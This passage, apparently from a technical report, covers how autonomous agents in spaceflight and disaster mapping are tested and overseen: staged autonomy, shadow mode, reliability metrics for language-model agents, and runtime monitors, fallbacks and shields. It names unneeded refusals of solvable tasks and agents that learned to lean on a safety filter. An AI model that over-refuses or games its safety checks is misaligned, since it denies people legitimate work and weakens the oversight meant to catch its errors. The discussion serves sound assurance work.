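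Simulation predicted how long the satellite would take poorly, but it predicted where the satellite would end up fairly well because the controller works by feedback. Once a second, the network receives the remaining error and the last command the wheels carried out, and it chooses the next command. If a wheel starts 20 seconds late, the network keeps correcting the remaining error. For an agent that must meet a deadline, engineers would need a generous margin or timing data from the real system.

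The satellite's classical controller did worse on the same kinds of test. It got within one degree on 3 of 7 turns in one series and 2 of 6 in the other, while the network did so on all 13. The classical controller succeeded on every turn only when the team relaxed the threshold to 1.8 degrees in the first series and 2 degrees in the second. The comparison was uneven, though. The mission's strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees, so nobody had tuned the classical controller for high accuracy, whereas the network's training rewarded it for reaching the same one-degree threshold used in the test. Djebko and colleagues offer the comparison as a reference and do not claim that learned control is better. The classical controller also moved more smoothly.

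The experiment's small size and its reliance on the satellite's gyroscope limit the conclusions. Thirteen successes in 13 turns are compatible with a failure rate as high as 21 percent. The satellite estimated its orientation by adding up readings from the gyroscope, which measures rotation. If the gyroscope wrongly reported an extra 0.02 degrees a second, the satellite would drift 2 degrees in 100 seconds while the data showed it holding still. The experiment is good evidence that the network can control a real satellite despite faulty wheels, but confirming where the satellite pointed would require an accurate outside reference, such as a star tracker.

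Few learned controllers have got this far. An earlier project, HOPAS, aimed to fly one on the European Space Agency's small satellite OPS-SAT. Its network would have adjusted a classical controller's output instead of replacing it. Djebko and colleagues report that full control by the AI never got beyond simulation and ground tests. The US Air Force flight of 2026 added a second satellite under a neural network's control.

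### Releasing control in stages

Every simulator leaves something out, so engineers can limit the resulting damage by giving the agent control of the real system one function at a time. The EO-1 team took about a year to go from its first onboard test to an agent that reacted to its own observations. The dates below come from Cichy and colleagues, and the last column is an interpretation of what each step exposed.

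| Date | Step | What could newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Software on board looks for cloud in images | It misjudges an image |
| May 2003 | The team checks the path from the agent to the flight software | Commands get lost or altered |
| July 2003 | The satellite carries out sequences that the planner wrote on the ground | A plan is unsuitable |
| August 2003 | The team uploads the complete agent | The software misbehaves on the satellite's processor |
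| October 2003 | The agent commands a dark calibration image, which measures the camera's signal without light, and sends it down | The agent commands badly during a simple job |
| January 2004 | The agent makes its first science observation | It turns or points the satellite wrongly |
| April 2004 | The agent analyses an observation and chooses another in response | It makes a poor choice that nobody reviewed |

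When each step adds little new, engineers know where to look first if something fails. The July step was especially useful because people could still read the planner's work before it reached the satellite. If the planner had made its first real plan on board in January 2004, engineers would have found it hard to tell a fault in the plan from a fault in the software that carried it out.

Good behaviour at one step supports only limited conclusions about the next. A year of perfect cloud recognition does not show that an agent can safely turn the satellite. Short steps also miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once a year on average has a 78 percent chance of staying hidden through a three-month step. Engineers should decide in advance what record will justify moving on, because a team under pressure can easily accept too little evidence. For example, 59 correct observations in a row would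 support, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 5 percent.

InnoCube's team loosened the limits on a single function in stages. In the first flight test, on 30 October 2025, the network could use only half the torque allowed later, and its wheels had lower speed limits. Engineers commanded that test live during a nine-minute stretch of one pass. By December the satellite was running lists of turns unsupervised for up to 15 minutes. The early tests were live partly because the software for running lists was not ready, but as in a cautious release, people watched the network's first tests and the tighter limits reduced the harm it could do.

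### Shadow mode and what it leaves out

Engineers can also collect evidence on the real system before giving an agent any control. In shadow mode, the agent receives live data and records what it would do, while people or older software make the actual decisions. The engineers then compare the agent's choices with those decisions.

AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to use shadow mode for Solo, its AI system for running spacecraft. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* describes how Solo supplements conventional flight software by monitoring about 2,500 sensors, looking for anomalies and deciding what to do next. On DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft due to visit a metallic asteroid, Solo will propose decisions in real time while engineers stay in command. A later mission, Autonomy-1, would put Solo in charge. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining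 company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports the company's claim that Autonomy-1 will be the first mission completed after separation from the rocket "without a single command from the ground".

A shadow flight can test things that a simulator can't. Solo would receive real sensor readings, including any noise and gaps. Engineers could count its false alarms and the faults that they found but it missed. They could also check whether it recognised problems sooner than they did, which matters a great deal when contact is infrequent.

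But the data only show the results of what the engineers did. Suppose a battery is getting warm, and Solo proposes switching off a heater while the engineers decide to turn the spacecraft away from the sun. The battery cools, but nobody learns whether switching off the heater would have cooled it too, or whether another part would have frozen an hour later. Solo then bases its next proposal on the state of the turned spacecraft, not on the situation its own decision would have created.

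The problem grows with every disagreement. If Solo disagrees with the engineers on 2 percent of decisions, independently each time, the chance that it agrees with them on 50 consecutive decisions is 0.98^50, or 36 percent. In the other 64 percent of runs, the record departs at some point from the path Solo would have taken. Agreement doesn't prove that Solo is right, because the engineers could make the same mistake. Competent engineers will also prevent many of the emergencies in which Solo's judgement would matter most.

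Shadow mode is weaker still for a controller like LeLaR. The network's inputs include the last command the wheels carried out, and in shadow mode that command would have come from the classical controller. Engineers could compare the two sets of commands but could not find out whether the network would bring the satellite to its target or how it would respond when a wheel did not carry out its command. A simulator can continue from the moment of disagreement to show what might have happened next, but this brings back the simulation-to-reality gap. Engineers can get direct evidence only by letting the agent act, first in cases where a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed.

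### Flying without a command link

AstroForge sensibly planned a shadow flight at the end of 2026 before putting Solo in command in 2027, but the shadow flight has since slipped. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* gave the fourth quarter of 2026 for the launch, while its *Payload Opportunities* now has 2027 in its heading. DeepSpace-2 is due to travel with IM-3, an Intuitive Machines mission to the Moon. According to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026), NASA lists IM-3 for early 2027, and Intuitive Machines has aligned it with a lunar satellite it plans to launch in March or April.

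Autonomy-1 is to fly on the first launch of Nova, a new rocket from Stoke Space. The company expects to launch in the first part of 2027, but in October the rocket's upper stage still had pressure and engine tests ahead, according to The Vanguard USA's *Stoke Space moves Nova upper stage to Moses Lake for testing*. If both missions kept to their schedules, they could launch within months of each other, and Autonomy-1 could even go first. If Autonomy-1 launched three months after DeepSpace-2, and Solo had made no mistakes in shadow mode by then, that record would still be compatible with one failure a month, before allowing for anything that shadow mode cannot test. To learn from the shadow flight, a team would have to be willing to delay the second launch.

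One reason to fly without ground commands is cost. Deep-space missions rely on limited communications, expensive ground stations and specialist teams, and AstroForge told Clubic that this becomes harder to sustain as the number of spacecraft grows. About a hundred operators worked in eight-hour shifts on OSIRIS-REx, NASA's mission to the asteroid Bennu. A small company that hopes to fly often cannot employ a hundred people for each craft. Flying without commands is also a cleaner test, because nobody can attribute a success to discreet help from Earth.

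AstroForge has another reason, which is that it lost contact with its first deep-space craft, Odin, in 2025. The Space Review reports the company's best guesses as a solar panel problem that left the craft short of power, or a tumble that kept it from pointing its antennas at Earth. Engineers on the ground could do nothing in either case. An agent on board might have stopped a tumble, but it could hardly have repaired a jammed panel.

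That is a good argument for putting an agent on board, but not for removing engineers' ability to send commands. Remote Agent's team could stop the executive after the deadlock and resume the experiment later. InnoCube's operators raised the wheel limits and uploaded a retrained network after launch. EO-1's ground staff could cut the agent off at the software bridge. None of this would be possible on a craft that accepted no commands, so the agent would have to recover from its own errors, including those its designers had not foreseen. Autonomy-1 will also carry COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the sun, so NASA as well as AstroForge would lose if Solo failed.

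The savings are also smaller than they seem. Autonomy-1 is still meant to send data home, so someone must pay for antennas to receive it. Most of the saving would come from needing fewer people to decide what the spacecraft should do, and a company can get that by leaving a working command link unused. AstroForge already advertises a compromise for the DeepSpace design, which can operate for a week or more without ground contact and still accept software updates. If engineers kept a link in reserve on a first flight and used it only to save the spacecraft, the flight would give almost the same evidence of autonomy. They could publish a log of every command sent, and an empty log would support the company's claim.

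## Testing agents built on language models

EO-1's engineers could trace a bad command to a line in a model, correct it and run the test again. An agent built on a language model has no such line to correct, and a second run may go differently even if the engineers change nothing. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can lead the agent to fetch a different satellite image the second time, which changes the input to every later step.

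*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured this variation by giving six models the same 19 tasks, such as retrieving data or scheduling, in a total of 1,140 runs. When a model called much the same tools in the same order each time, 90.2 percent of its results were correct, compared with 61.2 percent when the order varied. Operators can therefore treat a changing sequence of tool calls as a warning even when nobody knows the right answer. A stable sequence doesn't guarantee a correct result, since about one in ten was still wrong.

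The tasks are also more open-ended. EO-1's planner could schedule only the activities in its model, whereas a responder can ask a mapping agent any question, such as which clinics an ambulance can still reach, so testers cannot list every request in advance. They have to check the agent's steps as well as its answer, because a reply based on an image from before the flood can read as fluently as a correct one.

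### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, give an agent one attempt at each task and report the share it gets right. This does not tell an emergency service whether the agent would succeed again on the same request. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, then

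pass^k = p^k.

τ-bench tested agents on tasks that involved dealing with simulated customers. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, solved fewer than half the tasks. On retail tasks, its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25 percent.

Testers don't know p. They know only that c of n runs succeeded, and from this they can estimate

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

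where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent maps a flood correctly in 8 of 10 runs, so its accuracy is 80 percent. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only successes. The estimated chance that five runs will all be correct is 56/252, or 22 percent.

Calculating 0.8^5 instead gives 33 percent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut gives too high a value on average, because it can count the same lucky run several times.

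| Correct runs out of 10 | Shortcut, (c/10)^5 | Estimate of pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 59% | 50% |
| 8 | 33% | 22% |
| 7 | 17% | 8% |
| 6 | 8% | 2% |

An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent has a true pass^5 of 33 percent. If many teams each test it ten times, some will see nine successes and others seven. Their estimates will average 33 percent, while the shortcut will average 41 percent.

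A single team can still be far out. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the estimate, which is the sum, for r from 1 to k, of

[C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) ÷ C(n, k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)).

The bracketed term is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs share exactly r runs. The 22 percent in the example is a very rough estimate, because with ten runs its standard error is 29 percentage points for an agent with a true success rate of 80 percent. A hundred runs would reduce the standard error to 8 points.

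More runs cannot make up for too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate, but the correct figure was 7.3 because the test covered only 20 tasks. Similarly, a hundred runs on one flood show how consistently an agent maps that flood but provide little evidence of how well it would map another.

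Agents with the same average accuracy can also behave very differently. One agent might succeed 80 percent of the time on every task, while another always solves 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest. Their average pass^5, the chance of solving a task in all five attempts, is 33 percent for the first agent and 80 percent for the second. Operators could learn which tasks not to give the second agent, as air traffic controllers do with their tools, so testers should calculate pass^k for each task before averaging.

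*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that many studies report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time, pass@5 is 99.97 percent. The measure suits a programmer who can test five pieces of code and keep one that works, but not a rescue team that has five different flood maps and no such way to tell which is right.

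### What twelve mapping benchmarks measured

In October 2026 Angelidis and colleagues published an analysis of twelve benchmark studies of agents that answer questions with satellite images and maps. Only one study repeated its runs, none measured calibration, and only three included questions that the data could not answer. The other nine gave no credit for declining to answer, so an agent could never score worse by guessing. The analysis covers a selection of such studies, and all its numbers come from the original papers.

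Agents often chose the right tools and still gave the wrong answer. On the benchmark ThinkGeo, GPT-4o picked the right tool at 67.7 percent of steps but correctly answered only 9.8 percent of questions about ordinary optical images. In another study, the system Magentic completed 79.7 percent of its tasks by that study's count, but only 25.4 percent of its tool calls were correct, so completing a task is poor evidence that an agent did it correctly.

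DORA, a benchmark of 515 tasks from 45 disasters, helps explain the gap. Three agents that were given the correct order of tools followed the expert sequence exactly 26 to 29 percentage points more often, but their final accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points. The most common error, at 38.5 percent, was connecting a tool to the wrong earlier result, such as calculating the length of flooded road from a map of damaged buildings. Even the experts' sequences produced the right answer only 80.5 percent of the time, because the image-recognition tools made mistakes. Testers who measured those tools separately would know how much of an agent's failure better planning could fix.

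Accuracy also fell as tasks grew longer. In DORA, the best of five agents trailed the expert sequence by 7 points on tasks with two or three tool calls and by 56 points on tasks with eleven or more, though the gap did not widen with every increase in length. In another benchmark, success fell from 100 percent with one tool to between 32 and 70 percent with ten. Small errors at each step are enough to cause such a fall. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly only 0.95^10 = 60 percent of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found in 23,392 test runs that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became more complex, and that single-run scores on short tasks did not show this.

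Some scores depended heavily on the test's format or grading. On Earth-Bench, which uses multiple-choice questions, models without tools scored about 37 percent. LLaMA-4 scored 44.9 percent, slightly more than GPT-4o, although it gave its tools the right settings only 1.3 percent of the time. In another study, a language model used as a judge gave an agent 55 percent on unanswerable questions, while people who checked the same answers found about 80 percent correct. Rankings were also uncertain. DORA's six best models were within 2.6 points of each other, and in the one study that repeated its runs, scores typically varied by 2.4 points either way.

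The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, all predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do. Newer work still shows the same pattern. *TerraBench*, an Earth science benchmark published in June 2026, reports that leading models used tools better than open ones, but that all of them showed a significant gap between using tools well and answering correctly. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a similar weakness in more than 600 tasks based on NASA spacewalks. Models were good at retrieving procedures but much worse at planning several steps and handling unexpected events.

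### Declining to answer, and knowing how sure to be

Abstention means declining to answer or act because the data do not support a sound decision. GeoBenchX, one of the three benchmarks with impossible tasks, has 123 solvable tasks and 79 that agents should reject. Of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most solvable tasks, 55 percent, but it rejected only 17 percent of the impossible ones. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 51 percent and rejected 90 percent.

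Angelidis and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict abstention. Across the three benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and correct rejection was −0.25, 0.33 and 0.50, and none was statistically significant. But each correlation comes from only eight to eleven models. With eight, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The results do show that a service cannot assume that the most accurate model will also decline when it should.

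Testers need to penalise unnecessary refusals too. The o4-mini agent rejected about 99 tasks, of which about 71 were impossible, so it also turned away about 28 solvable ones, or 23 percent. The abstention F1 score combines the share of refusals that were justified (71/99, or 72 percent) with the share of impossible tasks refused (90 percent):

F1 = 2 × 0.72 × 0.90 ÷ (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.80.

An agent that refused everything would score 0.56, because only 39 percent of its refusals would be justified. *AgentAbstain* (2026) balances its tasks by pairing each case in which an agent should act with one in which it should not. It has 263 pairs and distinguishes requests that an agent should decline at once from those where the reason to stop appears only during the work. For example, a mapping agent might open the newest image and find cloud over the town.

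Letting an agent retry makes it answer more often, which can be harmful. On UnivEARTH, a set of yes-or-no questions about satellite data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first answered 40.0 percent of the questions correctly and 15.7 percent incorrectly, and gave no valid answer to the rest. After two rounds of correcting its own work, it answered 64.5 percent correctly and 26.0 percent incorrectly. The share of its valid answers that were correct hardly changed, going from 72 to 71 percent.

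Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as a missing one. For every 100 questions, the retries would then raise the total harm from 15.7 × 50 + 44 = 829 units to 26 × 50 + 9.5 = 1,310. They would reduce it only if a wrong answer did less than about 3.4 times as much harm as a missing one. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show the same change as a large improvement.

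To measure an agent's calibration, testers can group its answers by stated confidence. If an agent gives 90 percent confidence for each of 200 maps and 150 prove correct, its accuracy is 75 percent and it is overconfident by 15 points. The calibration error is the average of such gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

The agent also has to carry the uncertainty through each step of the task, and Angelidis and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to do this. Engineers take past images with known floods, widen each predicted flood until it covers the real one, and record how much widening it needed. They then widen every new prediction by a margin that would have been enough for, say, 95 percent of the past images. An agent that counts the residents inside both the original and the widened outline can report "between 3,000 and 5,000 people" instead of a single number.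 The 95 percent rate holds on average for images like the past ones, but it may not hold for a kind of flood that was missing from them.

### Earning autonomy in stages

Angelidis and colleagues propose giving mapping agents authority one level at a time. They name each level after the role the person keeps.

| Level | Person's role | What the agent does | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Finds images and looks up facts | It reports when no suitable image exists |
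| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a map for an analyst to edit | The map's accuracy, with its uncertainty marked |
| L3 | Consultant | Runs a job of several steps with checkpoints | pass^k on past disasters, and useful abstention |
| L4 | Approver | Produces a finished map for approval | Agreement with analysts on live events, and evidence that others can reproduce |
| L5 | Observer | Acts without approval | Suitable only for minor jobs, such as screening images for cloud |

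They judge that current evidence partly supports L1 and L2, and supports L3 only for short tasks. Nobody had published a study testing such an agent on past emergencies or in shadow mode, so L4 had no support yet.

To reach a higher level, an agent would have to pass through a protocol with five stages.

| Stage | Setting | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some unanswerable, each run five times | Stable pass^k, and abstention above the service's threshold |
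| R2 Replay | Archived emergencies | Maps within the service's quality tolerance |
| R3 Shadow | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Sustained agreement with analysts across types of disaster |
| R4 Supervised | Maps enter the normal quality checks | Few rejections over a set period |
| R5 Conditional | Minor tasks without approval | The service withdraws permission if performance drifts |

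The first stage would be cheap. The most expensive agent in the study with repeated runs cost $11.84 to run once on 93 tasks, so five runs would cost about $59. But five runs is the minimum for estimating pass^5. With only five, each task scores either 1 or 0, so only the average over many tasks is informative.

In the replay stage, testers use archives of past emergencies to give the agent the original dated request and the images available at the time, then compare its map with the one analysts delivered. This puts no one at risk. The language model's training data may include news reports of a famous flood or the published map, so testers should use emergencies that happened after that data was collected. The analysts' maps also contain errors, so where the agent's map differs from theirs, someone should check both against later evidence from the ground.

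Shadow mode should work better for mapping agents than for the spacecraft agents described earlier, because a flood is the same whether responders receive the agent's map or an analyst's. Testers can compare the two maps directly, but they still won't learn how responders would have acted on the agent's map.

### Objections to testing for trust separately

Waiting for better models may not give an emergency service a more dependable agent. Angelidis and colleagues report that the most accurate model on GeoBenchX rejected the fewest impossible tasks, and that retries produced more answers without making them more dependable.

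The reply is weaker for consistency than for abstention. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026) ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times each on cases that required finding the root cause of a fault. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and missed in others was 7 to 8 percent with Sol, compared with 32 to 36 percent with Luna. Better models can evidently be much more consistent, so part of the reliability problem may shrink without special effort.

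Progress on abstention is less certain. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which extra reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. It also reports that fabricated evidence led agents to commit to answers nobody could know, such as future prices and rainfall. A faulty flood outline from a tool used earlier in the task might mislead a mapping agent in the same way.

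Some requests will also remain impossible however good the model is. If one request in ten has no answer, an agent that answers every request will be wrong at least 10 percent of the time. A better agent might switch to radar, which can see through cloud, but it cannot map a flood that no satellite has passed over yet.

A second objection is that a person checks the map anyway. Angelidis and colleagues answer that people can check only what they see, and that reviewing a long chain of steps without the evidence turns into routine approval. They propose that the agent attach its sources to every claim, including image identifiers, dates, tools, settings and intermediate maps. Testers could then rerun the steps and measure evidence validity, the share of claims they can reproduce from the cited evidence. Rerunning the steps would catch a miscalculated area, but not an unsuitable image that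 gives the same wrong result each time, unless the reviewer noticed its date or had another source.

Abstention could also make agents less useful. Angelidis and colleagues reply that a wrong map does more harm than a declined request, and that each service can choose its own balance between the two. In an invented example, an agent gets 12 percent of its maps wrong when it answers every request, but 3 percent when it answers only the 60 percent it is most confident about. A risk–coverage curve plots such pairs, so a service can see how many requests the agent would have to decline to reach a given error rate.

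The GeoBenchX results support this reply. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini solved about 5 fewer tasks and correctly rejected about 58 more impossible ones, but the benchmark has an unusually high share of impossible tasks. If only one request in twenty were impossible, o4-mini would give about 38 fewer correct answers and about 37 fewer baseless ones per 1,000 requests. It would still be a good choice where a wrong map does far more harm than a missing one, but a poor choice where both do similar harm. Choosing it also assumes that an analyst is free to take the requests it declines. In a region with few analysts, a refusal may mean no map at all.

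### How NASA has checked its agents

NASA JPL used Anthropic's Claude, a model that takes in images as well as text, to plan two Mars drives in December 2025. Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and to set the waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software.

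Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving rovers. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. The rover's drivers reviewed the plan. Ground-level photographs, which the model had not seen, showed them the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and Spirit never moved again after driving into a sand trap in 2009.

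The drivers' review was valuable because they had information the model lacked. Self-criticism was a weaker check because the same model was judging the same images. The digital twin could show whether commands would work as intended, but it could reveal ripples only if someone had put them in its terrain. The rover also had its own navigation software, AutoNav, to steer around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's announcement describes a route made without input from human route planners, but Anthropic says people made minor corrections. On the scale above, the agent worked at L2.

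Two successful drives are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent, so most of the assurance came from the checks made before the drives. JPL could gather stronger evidence cheaply by replaying archived drives. Engineers could give the model only the images available on a past day, ask for several routes, and compare them with the drivers' route and with what the rover later found. The two drives covered about 1 percent of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had driven by October 2026. That month, NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described the rover as driving between waypoints selected by planners on Earth.

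NASA used another agent, called Holy Grail, to prepare for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of NASA's Johnson Space Center, described the agent in a speech published as ACT-IAC's *ICYMI ET&I Keynote Dr. Troy LeBlanc*. His team built it in November 2025 for the Moon to Mars program's safety office. It searches ten collections of records, including hazard reports and risk analyses, and answers questions in plain language. LeBlanc said that questions that once took weeks to answer now take minutes.

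The safety office required the agent, among other things, to cite its sources and resolve discrepancies in the data. The agent prepares a briefing with a risk-based recommendation but does not decide whether to launch. LeBlanc also wants staff to learn to be sceptical of its answers, and warned that "reliability does not automatically equal trustworthiness".

Chainguard's *Securing the next Moon Age*, a software supplier's account, describes what appears to be the same tool. The tool's developers first tried the usual method of splitting documents into passages and retrieving the relevant ones, but this lost the structure of large spreadsheets. They instead gave the agent access to structured tables, so that people could trace each answer to its data. FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI* reports that the agent uses Google's models and that NASA's public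 inventory of AI uses had no entry called Holy Grail.

None of these accounts gives an error rate or describes how NASA tested the agent's answers. The safe return of Artemis II does not show that the agent worked, because the decision to fly also depended on many other people and procedures. Citations help reviewers find false statements but not omissions. If the agent overlooked one hazard report among thousands, every source in its briefing could still be correct.

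NASA could test for omissions by planting known discrepancies in a copy of the records and counting how many the agent finds. It could also give the agent only the pre-launch documents from earlier missions whose problems engineers have since discovered. NASA should ask the agent each question several times, since a hazard that appears in four out of five briefings could be missing from the one that managers read.

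## Monitoring and overriding the agent while it runs

Tests and proofs miss some dangerous decisions, so engineers also add software that can block these decisions before they take effect. EO-1's executive and flight software did this with checks written for that satellite. Runtime assurance is a more general method that works even with an agent nobody knows how to verify.

### An untrusted agent and a trusted fallback

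The basic design has four parts. The agent proposes a command, and a runtime monitor checks whether the vehicle would stay safe under that command. A fallback controller, which is simpler than the agent and already verified, always has a safe command ready. A switch passes on the agent's command unless the monitor detects danger, in which case it sends the fallback's command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls this the Simplex architecture. One such system keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

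Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch, but not the agent. They can therefore retrain the agent without repeating the safety proof, as long as the vehicle and its limits stay the same. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes the safe mode of ordinary spacecraft as a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. Safe mode interrupts the mission, whereas a better fallback would let the spacecraft continue it.

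### When the monitor has to act

Suppose an agent steers a small spacecraft in a straight line toward a docking port. The craft is d metres away and closing at v metres per second, and its thrusters can slow it by at most a metres per second every second. Braking to a stop takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the craft covers

(v/a) × (v/2) = v²/(2a).

The monitor also needs some time, τ, to read the sensors, calculate and fire the thrusters, and the craft covers another vτ in that time. The fallback can stop the craft before the port only if

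d > v²/(2a) + vτ,

so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while this is still true. The reaction time must include the gap between checks, because the craft may cross the limit just after one.

With illustrative values of v = 0.2, a = 0.01 and τ = 3, the braking distance is 2 metres and the reaction distance 0.6 metres, so the monitor must act at least 2.6 metres from the port. At twice the speed, the distance is 9.2 metres. The 2.6-metre figure is too short because it assumes that the sensors are perfect and that the agent does not make things worse while the monitor reacts. Each row of the table adds one allowance to those above it.

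| Allowance | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Braking | 2.0 m |
| Reaction time of 3 seconds | 2.6 m |
| The agent accelerates toward the port until the fallback takes over | 3.3 m |
| The true speed is 0.02 m/s higher than the reading | 3.8 m |
| The true distance is 0.5 m shorter than the reading | 4.3 m |

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) gives a similar list for robots that approach satellites, and adds the craft's error in following its planned path. It also warns that a navigation system's estimate of its own uncertainty does not provide the error bound needed for a guarantee. If the distance reading is usually within 0.5 metres but occasionally 2 metres out, an allowance of 0.5 metres is not enough for a guarantee. A docking craft must eventually touch the port, so engineers would replace the full stop with a low limit on contact speed.

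### A verified stop for an inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* applies the design to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Its navigation software is unverified, so a small rule-based agent monitors the distance readings from a laser scanner. This safety agent's only plan is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A separate program then replaces every drive command with a zero-speed command until the danger has passed. *Safe-ROS* model-checks the safety agent and uses Dafny to prove that a model of the separate program gives the stop priority.

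In a simulated nuclear store, the navigation software steered too close to walls and objects so often that the researchers had to adjust its settings, and the safety agent still had to step in several times after that. In the laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles into the robot's way, and the robot stopped every time.

The proof shows that whenever the safety agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped, with no limit on how long this takes. The agent adopts the belief that the robot has stopped when it sends the stop command, without measuring the robot's speed. If the robot could brake at 1 metre per second squared and the system reacted in a tenth of a second, the 5 centimetres in the switching rule would be enough at speeds up to about 0.23 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot would need 17.5 centimetres. The proof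 would be just as valid for a robot that hit the wall first, so only the tests provide evidence that the robot stops in time.

### Correcting the agent as little as possible

Switching takes control away from the agent completely. A safety filter instead changes the agent's command only as far as safety requires. In the docking example, the filter tracks the margin

h = d − v²/(2a) − vτ,

which is the distance left after allowing for reaction and braking. It could, for instance, let the margin shrink by no more than 5 percent of its current value each second. A margin that shrinks this way gets ever smaller but never reaches zero. For the acceleration u toward the port, this gives

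u ≤ (0.05h − v) ÷ (v/a + τ).

The filter picks the acceleration within this limit that is closest to the agent's request. Suppose the craft is closing at 0.2 metres per second and the agent asks for full acceleration, 0.01 metres per second squared. At 10 metres, the filter reduces this to 0.0074. At 5 metres, it brakes gently at 0.0035. A switching monitor with the same margin would do nothing until 2.6 metres and then brake as hard as it could. The filter steps in sooner, but the agent can still complete the docking.

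Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, explain that a filter can enforce many limits at once, while a switch usually handles one or a few and tends to be more cautious than necessary. The Safe Trusted Autonomy programme used a filter to enforce 14 limits together and kept a switch for those it could not write as margins, such as total fuel use. But a filter needs access to low-level commands such as thrust. If the agent only chooses which way to point and another supplier's software turns the satellite, a monitor at the agent's level cannot directly enforce limits on torque or turning speed.

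When an agent chooses from a list of actions, a shield serves as the filter by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub tested shields on a simulated satellite. A neural network chose whether the satellite would photograph one of 32 upcoming targets, charge its battery, send data to Earth or slow its reaction wheels. The satellite failed if its battery ran out or a wheel spun too fast.

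The simplest shield allows any action that leads to a safe state, which may not be enough. Taking a photograph might leave a satellite's battery at 1 percent just as the satellite enters the Earth's shadow, when no later action could keep the battery from running out. A two-step shield also requires that the next state offers a safe action. Another version estimates the probability of staying safe after an action and allows the action only if that probability is above a threshold.

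Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained their networks on three-orbit runs and then ran them for 90 orbits. Shielded networks collected less reward per orbit than unshielded ones but more in total because they survived longer. When both ran under a shield, networks that had learned to avoid danger themselves could outperform one that had never needed to, especially when there were many targets.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* reports that agents trained with a filter in place came to depend on it to get them out of risky states, unless the training penalised them each time the filter intervened. A team that relies on both a careful agent and a filter could then be protected only by the filter, so it should also test the agent with the filter switched off.

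### False trips, missed trips and unsafe fallbacks

A monitor makes a false trip when it overrides a safe agent, and a missed trip when it leaves a dangerous one in control. A more cautious monitor misses fewer trips but makes more false ones. If one docking approach in 1,000 is heading for a collision and the monitor trips wrongly on 2 percent of the others, it will produce about 20 false trips for every real one. That may be acceptable if a false trip delays docking by a day and a collision destroys two spacecraft.

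In September 2025, a false trip delayed the cargo ship Cygnus XL's arrival at the International Space Station by one day. NASA reported that a conservative safeguard in the software settings had shut down the ship's main engine early on two burns, and engineers wrote a new burn plan. The safeguard did little harm because the ship was safe with its engine off, but an early shutdown during a Moon landing could cause a crash.

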